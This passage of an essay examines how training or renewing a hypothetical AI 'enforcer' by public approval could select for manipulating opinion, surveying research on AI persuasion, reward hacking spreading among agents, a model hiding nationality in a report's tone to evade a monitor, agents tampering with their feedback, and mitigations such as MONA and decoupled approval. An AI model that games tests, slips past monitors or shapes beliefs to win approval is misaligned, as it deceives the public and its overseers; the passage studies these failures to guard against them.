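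Rehearsal before a simulated public could be faster still, since no one would have to read a report first. El and Zou improved their models' messages this way, and real people also preferred the trained sales pitches. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) measures changes in belief directly. It compares models trained to persuade only perfectly rational simulated listeners with models trained on listeners who reason in various ways. The models trained on varied listeners changed beliefs more in cases they had not trained on, apparently by anticipating counterarguments and using weak evidence more carefully.

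The value of rehearsal depends on how closely the simulated public resembles the real one. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulated person whose beliefs shift with each message. The simulated person scored 81 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models playing the same part. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated respondents can misrepresent differences between groups, and that their answers can change with the order of the options. Some of the improvement from rehearsing reports on such a public would therefore come from exploiting its quirks, and would disappear with real readers. Even so, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns of people using simulated publics to test manipulative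 messages at scale.

If developers run the rehearsals and publish whichever report scores highest, the reports can become more persuasive even if the enforcer has no goal. An enforcer that set up rehearsals itself to win a vote would already be planning.

An enforcer could also get better at winning approval while in office, without retraining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and ratings and consulted them before each reply. Its behaviour on a set of test requests was stable until the 60th round, when it suddenly worsened. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, so this one incident seems to have been enough to change its behaviour.

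In a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models of the time a record of past cases and a new request. In one medical case, the model reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across 40 cases, the models responded 71.8 per cent of the time on average with an action that had earned good feedback before but was wrong for the new request. They never did so without the records. Telling the models to treat the records only as references reduced the figure to 51.4 per cent. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the experiment measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern but provides little evidence of how often one would arise.

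This kind of adjustment directly answers the population-of-one objection. An enforcer that published a report every week and kept notes on how people responded would satisfy all of Arthur's conditions. Its reports would vary, popular ways of writing would last longer than unpopular ones, and the notes would provide the memory.

### Many agents inside one enforcer

An enforcer that watched the whole world would probably run as thousands of agents working in parallel. Public approval could then select among the agents' practices, even if the public had no other enforcer to choose. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads through groups like this.

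The agents solved programming problems, each with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. In the main comparison, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who could read their teammates' earlier work, 94 per cent cheated if the record included a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent if it included only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so the cheating spread only through what the agents read.

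Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats. The 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record nearly always saw it marked as rejected, but 59 of them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

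The enforcer's agents might similarly read an archive of past reports and the approval each earned. If one agent happened to put deaths in an annex and its report earned high approval, others could adopt the practice within days. Vaid's agents each wrote their own version of a cheat instead of copying it word for word, and differences like these could allow a later round of selection to refine the practice.

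Such spread is far from inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. A new agent that inherited only written notes from an agent exposed to cheating was hardly more likely to cheat than one whose predecessor had seen an empty record (39 against 32 per cent). Warnings from honest agents also helped keep cheating in the networks at 12 per cent after three rounds. But these agents had an explicit rule against cheating, while an enforcer's agents might have no rule against annexes.

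### One public and one verdict

A vote on a whole term gives far less information about any one habit than a chatbot's separate ratings do. Suppose that using annexes adds two points to approval, while other events move approval up or down by about five points from one vote to the next. Distinguishing the effect of the annexes from chance would take about 100 votes, half with annexes and half without, or 500 years at one vote every five years. The developers could detect the same effect in a day by sending each version of a report to 5,000 readers.

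If an enforcer needed 50 per cent approval and had a 70 per cent chance of renewal, those two extra points would raise that chance to about 82 per cent. The advantage is smaller than in the earlier example, which assumed 90 per cent. After nine renewals, the probability that the enforcer in office shaped opinion would be only about 32 per cent instead of 52. Pooling approval into a rare vote therefore weakens selection considerably, unless someone also tests the reports one by one.

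A public report also can't match each reader's views separately, as a chatbot's answers can. But it can gain approval from both supporters and critics of the laboratory raid by changing a belief that both groups rely on, such as how many secret laboratories exist. Approval may therefore favour opinion-shaping over pandering more strongly for public reports than for chatbots.

The enforcer probably differs most from a chatbot in its control over the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such control helps even when the audience is perfectly rational and knows what is going on. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly to a judge. The same numbers apply to an enforcer that chooses how inspectors will assess its term in office.

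Suppose the public thinks it 30 per cent likely that the enforcer has performed well, and renews it if that probability reaches 50 per cent. With no inspection, it is never renewed. A strict inspection passes every good term and fails every bad one, so the enforcer wins renewal 30 per cent of the time. But the enforcer could choose a more lenient inspection, which still passes every good term but also passes some bad ones. The public knows how lenient the inspection is and adjusts its beliefs correctly:

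| Share of bad terms that pass | Chance of a pass | Belief in good performance after a pass | Chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 1/5 | 44% | 68% | 44% |
| 3/7 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 3/5 | 72% | 42% | 0% |

The enforcer does best by letting three bad terms in seven pass. It then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a pass leaves the public 50 per cent confident that the term was good, which is just enough for renewal. After a fail, the public knows that the term was bad. The public's confidence averages 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent, the same as before the inspection, so its beliefs are correct on average. Yet the enforcer wins renewal twice as often as under a strict inspection, and half of its renewals follow a bad term.

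Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational public could do better than 60 per cent in this example. But if people already believe that the enforcer is 70 per cent likely to have performed well, they will renew it without any inspection, and a strict inspection would cut its chance of renewal from 100 to 70 per cent. Approval would then favour an enforcer that revealed as little as possible.

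The model assumes that the enforcer cannot hide or distort a result. Laws sometimes impose similar constraints on others, as when drug companies have to register the design of a trial beforehand. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) drops the assumption. The sender privately runs as many tests as it likes and discloses only the results it chooses, while the audience understands that it may be doing so. Under a simple condition, the sender can still do as well as if it had bound itself in advance. A public that believed every passing result would be worse off, because the most lenient inspection would win the enforcer renewal every time.

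The prosecutor in the original example calculates the best strategy, but selection could produce it without anyone doing the calculation. If versions of the enforcer differed in how strictly they inspected, the more lenient ones would win renewal more often until people stopped trusting a pass. If the public was slow to notice the change, selection could push leniency well beyond three in seven before approval collapsed.

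### How persuasive AI already is

Even if selection favours persuasive reports, its effect on public opinion depends on how far messages can move people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

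The AI moved people by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of humans did:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. Coaching that let them practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. Of the people who had disagreed with the proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. An enforcer with many critics would benefit from this ability to convert opponents.

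In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could rarely tell which claims were false. An enforcer would have an unusually large supply of facts about its own work.

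Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model to persuade, so their experiments show what AI can do when asked, but they cannot show whether selection by approval would teach an enforcer to persuade. The participants had also agreed to the conversations, and most people would be less willing to spend 14 minutes discussing a raid. But the models are already out of date, and a superintelligent enforcer would presumably be more persuasive than any of them.

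Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later. If an enforcer faced a vote every five years, persuasion early in the term would therefore do little to win the vote unless the enforcer kept it up, and the vote would mostly select for persuasion shortly beforehand.

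An enforcer's effect on average approval depends as much on how many voters it reaches as on how persuasive it is. If one voter in 20 had such a conversation just before the vote, and it raised their approval of the enforcer by 12.9 points, average approval would rise by only about 0.6 points. An enforcer that answered every citizen's questions in private could have a much larger effect than one that only published reports.

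## Which ways of training and renewal weaken the pressure?

Approval selects for opinion-shaping only if the enforcer's conduct changes what people believe, those beliefs raise its score, and the score determines which behaviour survives. Designers could have someone judge each action before it affects anybody, measure approval in a way that gives no credit for influencing the people who express it, or limit what the enforcer publishes and how often it faces a vote. Each of these remedies has a drawback, usually that the enforcer is less capable or its mistakes are discovered more slowly.

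### Judging actions before they have consequences

In 2014 Christiano proposed building "approval-directed agents", which do whatever an overseer would rate most highly after long thought. "Approval" here means one person's considered judgement of a proposed action, not a poll. Such an agent playing chess makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. But its mistakes should be mild. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless too, whereas an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal might work hard to hide the error.

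A small panel with access to the hospital's records could rate how well each of the enforcer's draft reports on the laboratory raid informs the public. The survey after publication would not be used in training.

Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, so an action $a_t$, taken in situation $s_t$, earns

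$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent acts, the overseer rates the action by foresight, and training adjusts the policy using only the sum of these two values for that step. The overseer may think as long as they like or commission research, but the rating must not depend on what the action led to. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans this way if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

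*MONA* reports experiments on three tasks where an early step can corrupt how a later step is judged. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA training it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

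In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion and rejected the application. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

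The loan result matters most for an enforcer, because a report's tone can also convey a message that no monitor for false statements would flag.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026) re-examined the team's released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. According to that data, a neural network cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA it never cheated, and it did the job properly in 99.9 per cent of runs.

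That figure relied on perfect ratings. Heath replaced them with ratings from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, as a real developer might have to. The best version still never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so most of the failures probably reflect unfinished learning. The absence of cheating also gives little evidence that learned ratings are safe, because the agent could barely do the task.

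### How outcomes leak back in

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the ratings. In a further loan experiment, the researchers rated each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. Training was still myopic, but the model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone affected the frozen copy's decisions.

An enforcer's developers could easily make the same mistake. If they rated each draft by a simulated public's reaction, or by forecasts of the next vote, they would restore the reward for misleading people. *MONA* similarly warns that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, predict a good score and so reward the trick, without the overseer ever learning of it. To avoid this, the panel would have to judge how good a report is without considering how popular it will be.

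Even when done properly, MONA doesn't remove incentives that operate within a single step, which is why its creators say it can't cure sycophancy. Putting the hospital deaths in an annex also takes only one step, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive to do it. But the agent now has to impress the panel instead of the public, and a panel with the hospital's records won't believe that nobody died. That advantage disappears for claims that only the enforcer can check, such as how close the laboratory was to finishing its virus.

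A drawback of MONA is that the AI doesn't learn skills its overseers can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo baffled strong players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves by their expected effects would probably not have rewarded it. An enforcer might similarly fail to learn an odd-looking but excellent way of finding secret laboratories, and people could die as a result. Developers could limit the damage by training the enforcer's detection work on results and using MONA for its public statements, which don't require skills that overseers can't recognise.

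The size of the loss is unknown. David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2025 that he often recognises an excellent research proposal he could never have written, so a system trained on such judgements might far surpass its judges. Filan pointed out that the experts who watched move 37 had not dismissed it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how much better than the amateur it became.

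### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has no clear safety benefit and a major drawback, which is that somebody must predict an action's consequences instead of waiting to see them. To train AlphaGo this way, a supervisor would have had to understand the merits of each move, which might have delayed the program by years or decades.

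He also argued that myopic training need not produce short-sighted behaviour. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$. For any such ratings, there is a reward that leads a far-sighted learner to rank actions in exactly the same way:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. Suppose the panel rates silence at 10 and an alarming bulletin at 8. After silence the best available action will rate 10, and after the bulletin it will rate 12. With $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives silence a reward of 10 − 9 = 1 and the bulletin 8 − 10.8 = −2.8. A far-sighted learner adds back the discounted value of what comes next and arrives at 10 and 8 again. What the best policy looks like therefore depends on the ratings, and if the ratings reward long-term schemes, a myopically trained system will learn to carry them out.

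Ngo's example of such a scheme is a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the book would contain propaganda in favour of AI, the supervisor may rate the paragraph highly, either because imagining the propaganda sways them or because they foresee that the book will sell. Ngo thought that a supervisor with too little foresight for this to happen would also have too little to train a system for serious work. Building a rocket, for example, requires someone to see months ahead why particular bolts matter.

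Defenders of myopic training accept that it needn't produce short-sighted thinking. Their main argument is that a small mistake in a long-run reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available, because almost any such reward is easier to collect with more power. This rarely happens when an overseer makes a small mistake in rating single actions, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps the system took to gain power. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each turn of the wheel would not have approved of the circling.

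Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could correct an ordinary reward too. Replying in the interview with Filan, Lindner grants that the highest-rated policy might be manipulative. But he argues that training changes a policy gradually, and the preparatory steps of a scheme usually look strange, so training would strengthen them only if they earned better ratings than ordinary work.

Filan pointed out that this defence can fail when the overseer foresees the good result of a preparatory step but not how the system will get there. If the overseer doesn't foresee the result, the step earns no credit, and if the overseer sees the whole scheme, they reject it. Lindner agreed that the failure could happen but thought it uncommon.

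The defenders seem right about seizures of power, where some step would alarm almost any overseer. Their case is weaker for opinion-shaping. A panel could easily foresee that a series of bulletins will leave people calmer and more grateful, but miss that the bulletins do this by first making people afraid, because each one would look like ordinary public information. The defenders also hope for overseers more capable than the system, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but that would be hard to arrange if the enforcer were superintelligent.

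### Rating an action the enforcer did not take

Another approach keeps approval but changes how developers collect it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) considered agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In each situation, the agent's policy independently samples two actions. The agent carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and training adjusts the policy using only that rating.

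Suppose a frank report deserves a rating of 6 and an evasive one deserves 5, but publishing the evasive one puts people in such a good mood that they add 3 points to anything they rate that week. Under ordinary training, the evasive report gets 8 and the frank one gets 6, so training favours the evasive one. Now suppose the enforcer publishes each kind half the time, and people rate a separately drawn draft instead. The good mood is equally likely whichever draft they see, so it adds 1.5 points on average to both. The frank draft gets 7.5 and the evasive one 6.5, so training favours the frank one. Uesato and colleagues prove that the bonus cancels out on average whenever it is the same for every action a supervisor might be rating.

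They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which it could push. These are the results on the main task, with each method's average score in apples:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 | 1.2 |
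| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26 | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12 | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6 | 13.7 |
| True reward, safe from tampering | 6 | 14.8 |

Policy gradients adjust the policy directly, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action. Myopic approval alone prevented much of the tampering. Agents trained with it interfered with a block if they happened to pass one, but did not go looking for one. Adding decoupling reduced tampering to or near 6 per cent, the rate for an agent with nothing to gain from it. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the simulated supervisor was unusually well informed.

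The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed. Filters on harmful chatbot conversations backfired in a similar way, and the agreement penalty proposed to reduce sycophancy would also need a good detector. *MONA* likens training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive.

Decoupling would work less well for an enforcer that addresses a whole public, because an evasive report may not raise every rating equally. If people get used to reports that leave casualties off the first page, they may come to prefer that kind of report. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises its own rating in this way, and their proof doesn't cover such actions.

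Suppose the 3-point bonus in the example goes only to evasive drafts, and let $q$ be the share of published reports that are evasive. An evasive draft then gets $5+3q$ on average and a frank one gets 6. If fewer than a third of reports are evasive, training makes them rarer. Above a third, it makes them more common until nearly all reports are evasive. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling could still work while self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, and the example fits this. Developers would therefore need to start with a mostly frank enforcer, and public taste would have to stay the same.

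Decoupled approval also has a problem specific to writing. A supervisor can rate the idea of pushing a block without anyone pushing it, but people can only rate a draft report by reading it, and if it misleads them, it does so before they give their rating. Decoupled approval could therefore discourage the enforcer from using one action to make the public more likely to approve another, but it would not stop the annex in a draft from influencing people as they read that draft.

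### Giving no credit for changed minds

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that rewards an agent for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through a "delicate" part of the world. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy for a motivated agent to do harm by changing it. A person's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples, so the method would not reward an agent for effects it produces by changing them.

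In place of the ordinary return, the agent maximises

$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

where $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ is some default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have been in after the default. For the enforcer, the default might be a short notice of the raid written by the hospital. Suppose the annex version wins 66 per cent approval and the frank version 58, as before. But among readers who have already seen the hospital's notice, the annex version gets only 55 per cent, because it now looks shifty, and the frank one still gets 58. Training on the second pair of figures favours the frank report.

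A toy example in the paper shows what the method does and doesn't prevent. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent trained with the new objective takes the long path and gets a reward of 1, because it gets no credit for a route that opens only when the person is out of the way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because it has no goal of keeping the person out of the river. Similarly, an enforcer trained this way might never frighten people to gain support, yet still benefit from a panic it didn't start.

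Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the simulated news service where an outer loop had made recommenders change their audience. Users' interests drifted more slowly than without the method, and accuracy barely fell. Their interests still drifted because users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, and even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

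Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the side effects it has no incentive to produce are harmless, a property the paper calls stability. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. That reason is weaker if an enforcer has a monopoly, because it may be the only source people have on secret laboratories, and even its careless choice of words could shift opinion across a whole country.

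The method also requires an estimate of what people would have believed otherwise. For one report, developers could get it by showing the hospital's notice to a random sample of readers. Farquhar and colleagues show that over a longer period, experiments generally can't identify the effect without further assumptions. If an enforcer had spoken to everyone for 20 years, there would be no group who had never heard it, so developers would have to rely on a simulated public despite its quirks.

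An enforcer that gets no credit for changing beliefs also has no reason to inform anyone, though a good report is supposed to change beliefs. Its developers would have to reward accuracy separately and decide which beliefs count as delicate. Governments would disagree, for example, about whether the danger from secret laboratories is a plain fact or a political opinion.

### Rules for the institution

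Long terms weaken selection by making votes rarer. In the earlier example, nine renewals at five-year intervals raised the probability of having a shaper in office from 10 to 52 per cent. With 15-year terms, the same 45 years would include only three renewals, and the probability would rise to 19 per cent. A single non-renewable term would remove this source of selection, though approval could still influence the choice of successor.

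Pennsylvania's judges serve ten years between votes and become harsher only as the vote approaches. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation also fades within months, so a ban on publicity in the last months of a term might remove much of the remaining pressure. Britain restricts government announcements before general elections for a similar reason. The drawback of a long term is that an enforcer that goes wrong in its second year stays for another thirteen years, unless there is some other way to remove it.

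Independent audits affect a different link, the one between what happened and what people believe. An audit body would count deaths from hospital records, do its own inspection of the ruined laboratory, and publish the results before the survey. It would also decide how strict an inspection should be, because an enforcer that decides this for itself can win renewal twice as often as it deserves, as the example of Bayesian persuasion showed.

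Audited results could feed into training without the danger that MONA guards against, as long as the enforcer can't influence the figures. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the remaining mistakes misled people much less. But auditors can count the patients who died in the hospital far more easily than the people who would have died of the virus. An enforcer judged on audited harm might become too timid, much as judges facing a vote become too harsh, because one kind of mistake is easier to see. The auditors would also need their own staff, money and access to secrets, and a legislature that admired the enforcer might not provide them.

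### The American ban on agency propaganda

The United States has tried to limit self-promotion by federal agencies directly. Since 1913 a law has barred them from paying publicity experts unless Congress provides money for the purpose. Since the early 1950s, annual spending laws have also banned "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. Congress never defined the phrase, but its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), applies it to material that promotes an agency's importance, serves a political party or conceals that the government produced it.

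In practice the GAO has objected mostly to concealment. In 2004 it found that the health department had broken the law by making its videos about a new Medicare drug benefit look like independent television news. In 2005 it ruled against the education department for secretly paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to praise the No Child Left Behind Act. In 2015 it ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency for a social media campaign in which supporters' accounts sent out a message without disclosing that the agency had written it.

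The GAO has rarely found that an agency praised itself too much, because agencies have a legitimate duty to explain their work and the GAO gives them wide latitude. It also has no power to punish them. After the ruling on the Medicare videos, the Justice Department advised agencies that the ban didn't cover purely informative videos, even if viewers couldn't tell who had made them.

Another 2004 ruling is closer to the enforcer's case. The GAO found notable omissions and other weaknesses in a flyer and advertisements about the same drug benefit, but no violation. A similar rule would probably let the enforcer put the hospital deaths in an annex, since the report is openly its own work and every sentence in it is true.

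A required format would weaken the pressure more. If every report had to open with a sentence written by the auditors giving the number of dead, every version of the enforcer would put the deaths in the same place. The variance in placement would be zero, so by Price's equation approval could not select for it. Selection would still act on whatever the format left open, much as the booking chatbot began talking users out of their trips once it could no longer lie about them. A strict format might also delay an urgent warning about a real plague.

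### Accountability or insulation

All these remedies make the enforcer depend less on public approval, but that dependence also does good. Users' complaints helped end the GPT-4o episode after OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. People living near a raid may notice harm that a panel or an auditor didn't think to look for. If the enforcer's overseers share a blind spot or serve their own interests, a public vote may be the only check left. Many would also say that a power that can disarm whole countries needs the consent of the people who live under it, however well it behaves.

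The case for insulating the enforcer from public approval is that the public often can't tell good enforcement from bad. Most people never see the evidence on a laboratory, and a wise decision not to raid one may look foolish for years. Voters therefore reward whatever looks right to them, which gives an advantage to any version of the enforcer that happens to change their view of what looks right.

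The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole model this trade-off in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). An official serves up to two terms and in each chooses between two actions. One action is popular, and it is right with probability $p$, which is above one half. The official knows which action is right, and with probability $\pi$ shares the public's interests and prefers that action. Otherwise the official prefers the wrong one. There may be a vote between the terms, before the public learns which action was right.

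Suppose the enforcer has to choose between raiding a suspect laboratory, the popular option, and watching it. The table gives the expected number of right choices over two terms:

| Arrangement | $p=0.6$, $\pi=0.7$ | $p=0.8$, $\pi=0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| The public decides | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| The enforcer decides and never faces a vote | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| The enforcer faces a vote but follows its own preference | 1.44 | 1.25 |
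| The enforcer faces a vote and panders to win it | 1.30 | 1.35 |

If the enforcer follows its own preference, the vote helps, because an enforcer with good preferences is more likely to choose the popular action. Voters who keep the enforcers that chose it therefore end up with better ones on average. If the enforcer panders, voters get the popular choice in the first term, worth $p$, but learn nothing about the enforcer they are keeping, so the second term is worth $\pi$. The total, $p+\pi$, always falls between $2p$, the value of the public deciding for itself in both terms, and $2\pi$, the value of an enforcer that faces no vote. Pandering under a vote is therefore never the best arrangement.

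In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials pander when staying in office is worth more to them than getting their way now. An enforcer without goals wouldn't weigh the two, but developers who kept copying whichever versions won votes could end up with one that behaves as if it did. Maskin and Tirole conclude that insulating officials from voters is most attractive when the public is poorly informed, when becoming informed is hard, and when the results of decisions are slow to appear. An enforcer's secret work meets all three conditions. They also show that officials have less reason to pander if voters are likely to learn before the vote whether the choice was right, which is a good argument for quick audits.

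The model leaves out opinion-shaping, because the official can't change which action is popular. An enforcer that could make any of its choices look right would always win the vote, whatever its preferences, and in the first column the public would get 1.40, the same as with no vote. The enforcer would still appear accountable, but the public would gain nothing from the vote unless something else kept its information accurate.

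Designers could try to keep the vote as a safeguard without letting it fine-tune the enforcer. They would train on the panel's ratings, never use polls to choose between versions, and let the public remove the enforcer only if approval fell very low. In the earlier example, where the enforcer needed 50 per cent approval, annexes raised its chance of renewal from 70 to 82 per cent. If the threshold were 40 per cent, annexes would raise that chance only from 99.4 to 99.8 per cent. After nine renewals, the probability that a shaper held office would be about 10.3 per cent, hardly more than the initial 10 per cent.

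The lower bar would also protect a bad enforcer. One whose approval averaged 45 per cent would survive a vote about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent under the higher bar.
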